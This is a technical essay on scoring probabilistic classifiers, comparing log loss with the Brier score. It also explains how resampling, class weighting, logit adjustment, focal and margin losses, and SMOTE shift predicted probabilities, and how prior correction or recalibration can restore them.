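Accuracy does not reflect the model's improvement because it measures decisions only at a threshold of 0.5. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) connected proper scores for binary outcomes with simple choices between two actions. The threshold weights given earlier for log loss and the Brier score follow from such choices in a few lines.

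Suppose treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of $c$ and failing to treat an ill one incurs a loss of $1-c$. For a patient with risk $q$, the expected loss is $(1-q)c$ with treatment and $q(1-c)$ without it. Treatment has the lower expected loss when $q$ is greater than $c$, so $c$ is also the best threshold. At $c = 0.02$, for example, the loss from a missed illness is 49 times the loss from a false alarm.

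Now consider all thresholds at once, and give each a weight $w(c)$. An ill patient with a predicted risk of $p$ goes untreated at every threshold above $p$. A healthy patient with the same prediction receives unnecessary treatment at every threshold below $p$. Their total weighted costs are

$$\text{ill: } \int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc \qquad\qquad \text{healthy: } \int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc$$

If $w(c) = 1/(c(1-c))$, the integrals are $-\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$, which is log loss. If $w(c) = 2$ everywhere, they are $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$, which is the Brier score. (Flores, Schiff and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which does not affect rankings.)

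In the example, the two forecasts lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 0.222% and 8%. With either forecast, doctors would treat everyone at a lower threshold and nobody at a higher one. At a threshold of 2%, the constant forecast leads to no treatment and 100 missed illnesses, which are as bad as 4,900 false alarms. The model leads to 920 false alarms and 20 missed illnesses, which together are as bad as 1,900 false alarms.

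Accuracy gives no weight to thresholds between 0.222% and 8%, and the Brier score gives them 7.8% of its total weight. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold, so this range gets as much weight as the range from 8% to 77%. This is why the same improvement looks so much larger in log loss than in the Brier score.

The derivation assumes that people take the predicted probabilities at face value and set their threshold equal to $c$. Setting the threshold differently can change which model has the lower average cost. In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) compared a naive Bayes model, which treats features as independent within each class, with a decision tree. The tree had the better Brier score, 0.231 against 0.328. These scores equal the average costs when thresholds equal $c$ and all values of $c$ are equally likely.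 When they instead set the threshold so that the share of cases classed as positive matched $c$, the naive Bayes model had the lower average cost, 0.188 against 0.248.

A constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so a model that scores 0.328 must be miscalibrated. Its predictions still rank cases usefully, and the second way of choosing thresholds uses only this ranking. A proper score therefore measures the loss from using a model's probabilities without adjustment.

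### Log loss and the Brier score for small risks

If the true risk is 1%, the two scores penalize wrong forecasts very differently:

| Forecast | Increase in expected NLL | Increase in expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 65% | 1.0% |
| 0 | infinite | 1.0% |

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that the Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally whatever the true risk. An error of one percentage point adds 0.0001 to the expected score whether the true risk is 1% or 50%. Under log loss, forecasting 2% when the true risk is 1% adds 0.0031, about 16 times as much as forecasting 51% when the true risk is 50%.

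The Brier score depends only on the size of the error, so a forecast of zero scores better than any forecast more than twice the true risk. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thought this reason enough for meteorologists to abandon the score. In Jewson's example, an event happens one time in ten, and the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0% above a forecast of 25%. Jewson called the zero forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens fairly often, and proposed scoring forecasts by their likelihood instead. For binary events, this gives the same ranking as log loss.

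Jewson's argument appeals to intuition, and considering the thresholds at which people act shows when that intuition is right. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of 0 leads people with thresholds below 10% not to act when they should. A forecast of 25% leads people with thresholds between 10% and 25% to act when they should not. If all thresholds count equally, the forecast of 25% is worse because it misleads people across a wider range. But people who prepare for rare disasters usually have low thresholds, and for them the forecast of 0 is worse.

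In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) similarly suggest log loss for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. They compare the scores at a true probability of 0.001, close to an estimate of the chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also favours log loss for seasonal forecasts of drought in the UK.

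### How a few cases can decide the NLL

The NLL is a weighted sum of the mean losses of the classes,

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \sum_k \pi_k L_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the test set and $L_k$ is the mean log loss of the cases in that class. A rare class has a small weight but can have a very large mean loss. The next table adds up the losses of the 10,000 patients before dividing by their number.

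| Patients | Number | Total loss, 1% for everyone | Total loss, two risk groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, high-risk group | 80 | 368.4 | 202.1 |
| Ill, low-risk group | 20 | 92.1 | 122.2 |
| Healthy, high-risk group | 920 | 9.2 | 76.7 |
| Healthy, low-risk group | 8,980 | 90.3 | 20.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 560.0 | 420.9 |

(The last column is 0.1 out because of rounding.)

Ill patients are 1% of the total but account for 82% of the constant forecast's loss and 77% of the model's. The 20 ill patients in the low-risk group alone contribute 29% of the model's loss. Rare classes can also contribute a large share of the loss when there are many classes. In the long-tailed dataset, a mean loss of 7 on the tail classes would contribute as much to the NLL as a mean loss of 0.21 on all the other images.

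If the model had given five of those 20 patients a probability of exactly zero, its NLL would be infinite, like that of the Korean solar flare forecast. But its Brier score would rise by less than 0.03%.

Software usually avoids infinite losses by clipping, which replaces any probability below some small number $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can change which forecast has the lower NLL, so two papers that clip at different values could rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, each of the five patients adds 16.1 to the total loss, and the model's NLL is 0.0471, below the constant forecast's 0.0560. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-15}$, each adds 34.5, and the model's NLL is 0.0563, above the constant forecast's.

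In the threshold view, clipping at $\varepsilon$ ignores decisions with thresholds below $\varepsilon$ or above $1-\varepsilon$. The clipped score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of zero and $\varepsilon$ the same score. Setting $\varepsilon$ to the smallest risk anyone would act on makes more sense than accepting a software default. A forecaster can also avoid forecasts of zero, for example by using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the risk as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ events in $n$ cases. A group of 500 patients with no recorded illness then gets a risk of about 0.2% instead of zero.

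The strongest practical reason to prefer the Brier score is that no single case can dominate it. Serafini and colleagues note that likelihood-based scores can depend too much on a few observations, which may be wrong. If a clerk records a healthy patient as ill, a model that correctly gave that patient a risk of one in a million incurs a log loss of 13.8, as much as the constant forecast incurs on three patients who really are ill. Log loss also gives about as much weight to thresholds between one in a million and one in 100,000 as to thresholds between 1% and 10%, although few medical decisions depend on risks that small.

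Sensitivity to rare cases can also be an advantage. In a sample of 1,000 patients, about ten of them ill, the model's expected improvement in NLL would be 2.2 times its standard error, compared with only 1.4 times for the Brier score. Detecting this particular improvement therefore takes fewer patients with NLL, as long as the model makes no extreme errors.

When events are few, both scores may fail to distinguish between very different forecasts. Serafini and colleagues imagine 10,000 map cells and two forecasts, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. With either score, the confidence interval for the difference favours the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower forecast only if fewer than two do. If the higher forecast were exactly right, ten cells would have an earthquake on average, and the interval would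 favour that forecast only about one time in five.

### Comparing scores across base rates

The base-rate forecast has no skill at any base rate, but its scores vary enormously:

| Base rate | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 0.0010 |
| 1% | 0.0560 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |

An NLL of 0.05 is therefore modest if 1% of cases are ill but excellent if 10% are. Hoessly shows the same problem with the Brier score, using simulated patients. In one population, predictions biased upward by 10 percentage points typically scored 0.064. In another, where true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, predictions that exactly matched the true risks typically scored 0.167. Because lower Brier scores are better, a reader comparing the two would choose the biased model.

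A skill score compares a model with the base-rate forecast for the same population:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{score of the model}}{\text{score of the base-rate forecast}}$$

Skill is 0 for the base-rate forecast, 1 for a forecaster who is always certain and right, and negative for any forecast worse than the base rate. The model with two risk groups has a skill of 25% on log loss and 5.5% on the Brier score. In the previous section's decomposition, skill is sharpness minus calibration error, all divided by uncertainty. With several classes, the reference forecast gives each class its prior probability. This forecast has an NLL of 4.01 on a natural test set from the long-tailed dataset. On a balanced test set, the corresponding forecast gives every class 1% and has an NLL of 4.61.

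Skill scores make comparisons between datasets fairer, but they do not remove the effect of the base rate. Suppose the same model moves to a hospital where 10% of patients are ill. As before, 80% of the ill and 9.3% of the healthy fall in the high-risk group, and someone updates the predicted risks to match the new base rate. The skill is now 36% on log loss and 33% on the Brier score, although the model separates ill patients from healthy ones exactly as well as before. (Accuracy still shows no improvement over the base-rate forecast, because the risk in the high-risk group is now 48.9%.)

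A skill score near zero does not prove that a model is bad. Hoessly notes that if every patient's true risk is close to the average, even a model that predicts each risk perfectly scores about the same as one that always predicts the base rate. The reference forecast's score measures the initial uncertainty, but not how much of it a model could have removed.

### Averaging over plausible costs and prevalences

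Log loss and the Brier score both average over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range, from $a$ to $b$. If the weight is even in log-odds, the average cost is

$$\frac{\mathrm{NLL}(\mathrm{clip}(p)) - \mathrm{NLL}(\mathrm{clip}(y))}{\ln\frac{b}{1-b} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

where clipping raises values below $a$ to $a$ and lowers values above $b$ to $b$. The second NLL is that of a forecaster who knows every outcome $y$, after the same clipping. (The paper prints this formula with its sign reversed.)

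They tried the method on US data about breast cancer risk. Doctors may prescribe the drug tamoxifen to prevent the disease when a woman's risk is high enough, but recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, boosted decision trees adapted to a 2% threshold, had a worse log loss than the standard version (0.193 against 0.155) but a better bounded log loss between 1.66% and 3% (0.0123 against 0.0153).

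The adapted model was hardly better at telling patients apart. It had a 59% chance of giving a higher risk to a random woman with cancer than to a random woman without, compared with 60% and 61% for two simpler models. The simpler models and the standard version had the same bounded scores to three significant figures, which suggests that all three led to nearly the same treatment decisions in that range. The adapted model's advantage probably came mostly from more useful probabilities near the thresholds.

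*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) holds the costs fixed and varies the prevalence, the reverse of that method. An analyst chooses the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, and the score is the average net benefit over that range, weighted evenly in log-odds. With bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, about half the weight falls on prevalences below 1 in 1,000. Net benefit here counts each treated ill patient as 1 and each untreated healthy patient as $c/(1-c)$.

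At each prevalence, the method applies prior correction, which uses Bayes' rule to adjust predicted probabilities to a different class prior, and assumes that doctors treat everyone whose corrected risk exceeds $c$. Doubling the prior odds doubles every patient's predicted odds, so it has the same effect on decisions as halving the threshold odds. An average over prevalences therefore becomes an average over thresholds, which clipping can again compute.

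For the model with two risk groups and a treatment threshold of 2%, doctors should treat only the high-risk group if the prevalence is between 0.24% and 8.5%. They should treat nobody below that range and everybody above it. The model affects decisions only within that range, so a score that averages over much higher or lower prevalences is a poor measure of the model's value.

Anyone who implements the score should check the algebra. The constant in the main formula is twice as large as it should be, so a perfect classifier scores 2 at $c = 0.5$, where net benefit equals accuracy and cannot exceed 1. This error does not affect rankings, but several formulas in the appendix have reversed signs, and using them as printed would rank the worst model first.

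Flores, Smith and colleagues illustrate the approach with a public sample of intensive-care patients and an established score for predicting death in hospital. The score was more accurate for African American patients than for white patients, but this was because the groups had different death rates. When they compared the groups at equal death rates, the score was less accurate for African American patients at every rate. They caution that the sample is too small for general conclusions.

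The method assumes that each hospital knows its own prevalence and corrects the probabilities for it. Suppose a hospital where 10% of patients are ill uses the uncorrected predictions. The low-risk group has a predicted risk of 0.222% and goes untreated at a threshold of 2%, although its real risk is 2.4%. The average over prevalences would not include this mistake.

Prior correction also assumes label shift, meaning that the share of ill patients changes but the features of ill and healthy patients do not. Flores, Smith and colleagues consider this reasonable when a disease causes the features, as in diagnosis, but not when the features cause the outcome, as in weather forecasting. The assumption can fail in diagnosis too. Suppose a screening programme has a prevalence of 0.5% and catches the disease earlier, while it is milder, so that only 50% of ill patients fall in the high-risk group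 instead of 80%. Prior correction would give the low-risk group a risk of 0.11%, but the actual risk would be 0.28%. Reweighting the original test set could not reveal this error, because the set does not contain the milder cases.

Fixing the costs is also a strong assumption. If the treatment threshold were 5% instead of 2%, the two-group model would affect decisions at prevalences from 0.61% to 19%, instead of from 0.24% to 8.5%. Averaging over both costs and prevalences would account for uncertainty in each, but the resulting formulas involve special functions called dilogarithms, which Flores, Smith and colleagues consider too opaque for practical use.

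## How resampling, weighting and logit adjustment change probabilities

Developers who want a classifier to find more cases of a rare class often train it on data in which that class is more common. From 10,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, they might keep all the ill patients and a random 100 of the 9,900 healthy ones. This raises the base rate of illness in the training data from 1% to 50%. Because the healthy patients are chosen at random, the sampling does not systematically change the characteristics of either group. When only the base rate changes, Bayes' rule gives the exact effect on every predicted probability.

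### How a new class prior changes the odds

Let $\pi$ be the base rate in the population. The odds of illness for a patient with features $x$ are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)} \;=\; \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{P(x\mid \text{ill})}{P(x\mid \text{healthy})}$$

The likelihood ratio depends only on how features vary within each class, so it is the same in the population and in the training set. If the training set has a base rate of $\pi'$, then

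$$\text{new odds} \;=\; \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Raising the base rate from 1% to 50% multiplies everyone's odds by 99, whatever their features, which adds $\ln 99$, or 4.595, to every prediction on the logit scale. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved this for true probabilities. He pointed out that it lets people train a classifier on one population and use it on another, which almost all machine learning research assumes they cannot do.

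Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the version for any number of classes. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ under the old prior $\pi$, its probability under the new prior $\pi'$ is

$$p'_k \;=\; \frac{(\pi'_k/\pi_k)\,p_k}{\sum_j (\pi'_j/\pi_j)\,p_j}$$

In a neural network, adding $\ln(\pi'_k/\pi_k)$ to the logit of each class $k$ has the same effect. Suppose a network trained on the 100-class long-tailed dataset gives an image a 60% probability of belonging to the largest class and a 2% probability of belonging to the smallest. Prior correction to a balanced prior multiplies the odds of the smallest class relative to the largest by 100, so the smallest becomes 3.3 times as probable as the largest.

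Without such a correction, a network's predictions still reflect the training prior, even on data with different class frequencies. In *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, Hong, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 and tested it on a balanced set. On average, it still gave higher probabilities to the classes that were common in training than to the rare ones.

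### The two risk groups after balanced training

The model from the previous section puts a tenth of patients in a high-risk group, with a risk of 8%, and the rest in a low-risk group, with a risk of 0.222%. Suppose developers retrain it on balanced data and it learns the new probabilities perfectly.

| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, high-risk group | 8% | 89.6% |
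| Predicted risk, low-risk group | 0.222% | 18.1% |
| Accuracy, natural test set | 99% | 90.6% |
| NLL, natural test set | 0.042 | 0.391 |
| Accuracy, balanced test set | 50% | 85.4% |
| NLL, balanced test set | 1.626 | 0.411 |

On the natural test set, the retrained model is worse on both scores. Its NLL is about seven times that of forecasting 1% for everyone, and its predicted risks differ from the true ones by 0.24 on average. The entire 0.349 increase in NLL is calibration error, because the retrained model still gives the two groups different predictions and so has the same refinement error as before.

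On the balanced test set, the retrained model is better on both scores. The original model does worse there than a forecast of 50% for everyone, which has an NLL of 0.693.

Accuracy and NLL therefore agree when both come from the same test set. They disagree if someone reports balanced accuracy, which rises from 50% to 85.4%, next to NLL on the natural test set, which also rises and so gets worse. The two models contain the same information about each patient, and the ranking flips only because the two scores are based on different class priors. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that retraining made the model better at recognizing illness but worse at estimating probabilities.

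Subtracting $\ln 99$ from the retrained model's logits restores the original probabilities of 8% and 0.222%, and so restores the original accuracy and NLL. Anyone comparing two classifiers trained at different priors can first correct both to the test set's prior. If the classifiers then agree, the difference in priors caused their disagreement.

### Sampling and class weights

Undersampling discards cases from the common class, as in the example. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, studied how this biases predicted probabilities. Their correction, as Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, present it, uses the share $s$ of the common class that developers kept:

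$$p = \frac{s\,p'}{s\,p' + 1 - p'}$$

Here $p'$ is the prediction of the model trained on the reduced data. With $s = 1/99$, a prediction of 89.6% becomes 8%. The formula adds $\ln s$ to the logit, so it is an ordinary prior correction.

The correction removes the bias but cannot restore the discarded information. Of the 100 healthy patients who remain, about nine belong to the high-risk group, and by chance there could easily be six or twelve. If the training set includes all 80 ill patients in that group, the group's estimated risk after correction would be 11.9% with six healthy patients and 6.3% with twelve. With the full dataset, a similarly unlucky sample would move the estimate only as far as 7.8% or 8.2%. The main argument for undersampling is that it saves computing time on datasets with millions of cases, where a small share of the common class may still be enough.

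Oversampling repeats cases of the rare class instead. Including each of the 100 ill patients 99 times also gives a base rate of 50% and multiplies the odds by 99. This keeps all the original data but adds no new information, because the 9,900 ill cases are copies of the same 100 patients, whom a flexible model can memorize.

Class weighting keeps the data unchanged and multiplies the loss of each case by a number $\alpha_k$ that depends on its class. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) shows that the expected weighted loss is proportional to the expected unweighted loss in a population where class $k$'s share is proportional to $\pi_k\alpha_k$. Weighting ill patients by 99 and healthy ones by 1 therefore trains the model toward the same probabilities as balanced sampling, and the same correction undoes it.

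In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) tested this on about 112,000 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labeled as showing pneumonia. They gave pneumonia a weight of 0.99 and its absence a weight of 0.01, as earlier researchers had done. An X-ray with a 50% chance of showing pneumonia should then get a score of 99% under the formula. Their networks' average scores closely followed the predicted curve, and inverting the formula brought the scores close to calibration.

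Weights may change the odds less than the formula predicts in a network that can fit its training data perfectly. Menon and colleagues note that a solution with zero training loss has zero loss under any weights, so no other solution can have a lower loss, whatever the weights. If weights meant to multiply the odds by 99 multiplied them by only 20, dividing the odds by 99 would make the corrected risks far too low.

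Choosing a class balance also amounts to choosing a decision threshold. After balanced training at a base rate of 1%, a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 1%, so the model predicts illness for anyone whose risk is above average. If doctors should treat patients whose risk exceeds 2%, a balanced training set gives the wrong threshold. Elkan showed that developers can make a prediction of 50% correspond to a true risk of $c$ by multiplying the number of healthy cases by $c/(1-c)$. For a threshold of 2%, they would keep one in 49 healthy patients, or 202 for the 100 ill ones.

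Elkan nevertheless recommended training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards. Resampling has little effect on what some models learn. A naive Bayes model describes each class separately, so a change in class shares alters only its estimate of the prior. Elkan proved that one criterion for splitting decision trees, based on square roots, chooses the same splits at any base rate. The base rate does affect the more common criteria, but Elkan argued that the effect is usually small. Pruning, which removes branches after the tree has grown, is much more sensitive to the base rate. When all classes but one are rare, a standard algorithm often prunes the tree to a single node that always predicts the common class.

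### Balanced softmax and logit adjustment

Neural networks can also take the class prior into account inside the loss function. Let $f_k$ be the network's logit for class $k$, and $\pi_k$ the share of that class in the training data. For a case from class $y$, balanced softmax uses the loss

$$-\ln\frac{\pi_y\,e^{f_y}}{\sum_k \pi_k\,e^{f_k}}$$

Training on the imbalanced data fits the whole fraction to the class probabilities under the training prior. Because the factors $\pi_k$ account for that prior, the logits do not include it, and their ordinary softmax, $e^{f_y}/\sum_k e^{f_k}$, estimates the class probabilities under a balanced prior.

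For a patient in the high-risk group, the best difference between the logits for illness and health is 2.153, which gives a probability of 89.6%. The loss function subtracts 4.595 from this difference during training, leaving −2.442, which corresponds to the true risk of 8%. A developer can report either probability, or one for another prior, without retraining the network.

Menon and colleagues call the same idea the logit-adjusted loss and include a factor $\tau$ that multiplies the log priors. Balanced softmax is the case $\tau = 1$. Some versions use class counts instead of class shares, which adds the same constant to every logit and so leaves the softmax unchanged. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, ran both versions on synthetic data with an imbalance ratio of 30 and got identical results after rounding.

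Developers can instead train a network in the ordinary way and adjust only its decisions. They choose the class with the highest value of

$$f_k - \tau\ln\pi_k$$

For the two risk groups, with $\tau = 1$, this means predicting illness whenever the risk exceeds 1% instead of 50%, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same as after balanced training. If the developers keep reporting risks of 8% and 0.222%, the NLL on the natural test set stays at 0.042. If they instead report the softmax of the adjusted scores, it rises to 0.391. Two papers can therefore report the same accuracy but very different NLLs for the same network and adjustment.

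Adjusting the loss and adjusting the decision would give the same classifier if training always found the best solution. Menon and colleagues expect no difference when the loss is convex, because a convex loss has no local minima other than the global one. The loss of a deep network has many, so adjusting it during training can lead to a different solution. In their experiments, adjusting the loss gave slightly better balanced accuracy than adjusting the decisions afterwards with $\tau = 1$. This gain could reflect an improvement in refinement, which prior correction would not remove.

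The factor $\tau$ can compensate for poor calibration. Suppose a network is overconfident and doubles every true log-odds, so it gives the high-risk group a probability of 0.75% instead of 8%. Adding $\ln 99$ to the logit raises this to only 42.8%, so the network still predicts that nobody is ill. With $\tau = 2$, the adjustment is twice as large and both groups get the right predictions. Choosing the class with the highest $f_k - \tau\ln\pi_k$ is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of $\tau$, subtracting the log priors once, and choosing the highest result. When a tuned $\tau$ improves accuracy, part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting overconfidence.

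Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022) stress in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* that logit adjustment must start from calibrated probabilities. They found that networks trained with balanced softmax were still poorly calibrated, and used mixup to correct this. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. It leaves the average class shares unchanged, so the adjustment for the prior remains valid.

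Applying two corrections for the same imbalance can make predictions worse. Full class weights multiply the odds by 99, and balanced softmax multiplies them by 99 again, for a total factor of 9,801. Both groups then get predicted probabilities of illness above 95%, so the network classifies everyone as ill and balanced accuracy falls back to 50%. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a milder case on long-tailed CIFAR-100. Logit adjustment alone gave an accuracy of 47.2%, but adding class-balanced sampling reduced it to 45.0%, because the drop in accuracy on common classes outweighed the gain on rare ones.

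Menon and colleagues prove that a loss can use any mixture of weights and logit shifts, and the target is still the balanced probabilities, provided that the weights and shifts together correct for the prior exactly once.

### Losses that change more than the prior

Some methods for imbalanced data distort probabilities in ways that prior correction cannot repair, because they do not multiply all odds by the same factor. Focal loss is a popular example. For a case whose true class has a predicted probability of $p_y$, the loss is

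$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\ln p_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is log loss. With $\gamma = 2$, a case with a probability of 0.9 for its true class contributes 1% of its log loss, so training concentrates on harder cases. The formula does not contain the class prior.

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimizing focal loss preserves the order of the class probabilities, so with unlimited data it leads to the same predicted classes as log loss. But focal loss is not strictly proper for any positive $\gamma$, and the probabilities that minimize it are usually wrong. Any top probability between 50% and 100% is too low, and sufficiently small top probabilities, which can occur with three or more classes, are too high.

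Margin losses, such as label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM), require the logit of the true class to exceed the others by a margin, which is larger for rare classes. In the form that Menon and colleagues analyse, a case from class $y$ has the loss

$$\ln\Big[1+\sum_{k\ne y} e^{\delta_y+f_k-f_y}\Big]$$

where the margin $\delta_y$ is proportional to $\pi_y^{-1/4}$. This resembles balanced softmax, but the shift between two classes depends only on which of them is the true class. In balanced softmax, it depends on the ratio of their priors.

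The table below compares the predictions that minimize each loss, given unlimited data and a model that can assign any probability to each group. It also includes a hypothetical patient with a true risk of 50%. The margins are exactly $\pi_y^{-1/4}$, as in a synthetic test by Menon and colleagues, which gives 3.16 for illness and 1.00 for health. The NLL is for the two risk groups on the natural test set.

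| Training method | True risk 0.222% | True risk 8% | True risk 50% | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.222% | 8% | 50% | 0.042 |
| Balanced sampling, full class weights or balanced softmax | 18.1% | 89.6% | 99% | 0.391 |
| Full class weights and balanced softmax together | 95.6% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 3.43 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 9.5% | 28.7% | 50% | 0.135 |
| Margin loss | 0.08% | 3.4% | 74.6% | 0.045 |

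Focal loss multiplies the odds by 47 for the low-risk group, by 4.6 for the high-risk group and by 1 for the patient at 50%. No prior correction can undo all three. Here the distortion happens to be very close to shrinking every logit to 37% of its true value, so temperature scaling would remove nearly all of it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give an exact correction for any number of classes. The true probability of class $k$ is proportional to $p_k/\varphi(p_k)$, where

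$$\varphi(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\,p\ln p$$

This correction assumes that training has minimized the expected loss. Networks trained with focal loss are sometimes well calibrated without any correction, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that this is because focal loss tends to make networks underconfident, which offsets the usual overconfidence of deep networks. If so, applying the correction would make such a network overconfident.

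The margin loss lowers small risks and raises larger ones, which makes predictions more extreme. It also moves the decision threshold much less than balanced accuracy requires. The model predicts illness only when a patient's true risk is above 43%, compared with 1% after balanced training, and neither risk group reaches 43%. Menon and colleagues prove that with two classes the distortion can always be inverted, and they give an explicit formula for the true probability in terms of the model's score. Someone who knows the margins could use this formula to recover the true risks, but correcting for a prior would not recover them.

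Weight normalization is applied to a trained network. Each class's logit is computed from a vector of weights, and these vectors are often longer for common classes. Dividing each vector by its length is meant to remove this advantage. But this multiplies the logits by different numbers instead of adding constants to them, so adding the same constant to every logit, which doesn't affect the original probabilities, can change the normalized ones. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 0 and −1, 73% and 27%. If the weight vectors have lengths of 1 and 0.25, normalization changes the first pair to 2 and 4 and the second pair to 0 and −4, so the second class gets a probability of 88% in the first case and 1.8% in the second.

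Menon and colleagues also found that the lengths of the weight vectors depend on the training algorithm. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, common classes had longer vectors. Under Adam, length was either unrelated to class frequency or smaller for common classes, and normalization did not help with the imbalance.

### Why synthetic cases are different from repeated ones

SMOTE, which Nitesh Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, is a form of oversampling that creates new minority cases instead of repeating existing ones. It picks a minority case and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, then places a synthetic case at a random point on the line between them. This gives the model more variety than copies would. But Elkan's result requires that resampling leave the distribution within each class unchanged, and SMOTE changes it because points between real cases are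 less spread out than the cases themselves.

For example, suppose 1% of people are ill, and a blood marker follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in healthy people and on 2 in ill ones. If a simplified SMOTE interpolates between random pairs of ill patients instead of near neighbours, the synthetic patients cluster too closely around 2. After prior correction, a model that learned the balanced data perfectly would estimate a risk of 8.5% at a marker of 2, where the true risk is 6.9%. At a marker of 4, it would estimate about 65% instead of 80%.

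The most obviously ill people would thus get predicted risks that are too low. Joining near neighbours reduces the distortion, but even the nearest neighbour may be far away when a class has few cases or the data have many features. Prior correction removes the factor of 99 but leaves these smaller errors, which vary from patient to patient. Developers would need to recalibrate the model on real cases to remove them, and even that would not be enough if the errors differ among patients with the same prediction.

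### When prior correction fails

The derivation assumes label shift, which did not hold in the screening programme described earlier because it found milder cases. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a partial solution that divides each class into unknown subclasses and estimates how their shares have changed. Severe and mild cases could then have separate priors, but the training data must still contain some of each.

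Very small classes can violate the assumption even when the population has not changed. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that a few training images of a tail class may represent its test images poorly. If the smallest class is a bird with five training images, all five might show it from the side. The network's likelihood ratio for a front view would then be unreliable, and multiplying it by the right ratio of priors would not improve it.

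A model can also fail to learn the probabilities of its own training data. Phelps and colleagues simulated this with undersampled data whose true probabilities they knew. Prior correction was exact when the model was perfect. They then distorted the model's predictions towards 0 and 1, in a population where about 11% of outcomes were positive. After prior correction, the distorted predictions had an NLL of 0.364, compared with 0.322 for the true probabilities. This was also worse than forecasting 11% for everyone, which would have scored about 0.348.

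If there are enough labelled cases at the natural prior, fitting a recalibration function is safer than relying on the formula. Platt scaling, a common choice, fits a logistic regression to the model's output. Phelps and colleagues prove that it cannot fix a perfect model trained on undersampled data if the regression's input is the predicted probability. If the input is the logit, the regression can reproduce prior correction, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of $\ln s$. For models with unknown faults, they recommend replacing the straight line with a smooth curve. In the simulation with predictions distorted towards 0 and 1, the curve reduced the NLL to 0.322.

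The wrong kind of recalibration can also change which model looks best. With Platt scaling on the predicted probabilities, a model whose predictions were distorted towards 0.5 scored slightly better than the perfect model. Flexible smooth curves also need enough data to fit well. When only about 0.2% of outcomes were positive, with 100,000 cases for recalibration, prior correction of a nearly perfect model did as well as the best of the fitted alternatives and clearly better than the smooth curves.

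Another possible error is to use the training set's class frequencies as the model's prior when the model has not fully learned them. A network trained with logit adjustment for a balanced prior should give every class the same average probability on balanced data. If it does not, *Prior2Posterior* (2024) treats those averages as the model's effective prior and corrects the probabilities to match the intended prior. This correction raised the accuracy of twelve already trained networks by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

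Prior correction requires knowing the prior in the new population. Saerens and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabelled cases. Their method starts with the training prior and averages the model's predictions over the new cases to get a new estimate. It then corrects the predictions to that estimate, averages them again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This is an instance of the expectation–maximization algorithm, and each round makes the new data more likely under the estimated prior.

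For the retrained model with two risk groups, the first three estimates of the base rate are 25.2%, 13.7% and 8.8%, and later estimates slowly approach the correct 1%. Saerens and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on balanced artificial data. The estimated share of one class was 14.7%, when its true share was 10%. Correcting the network's outputs with this estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true share.

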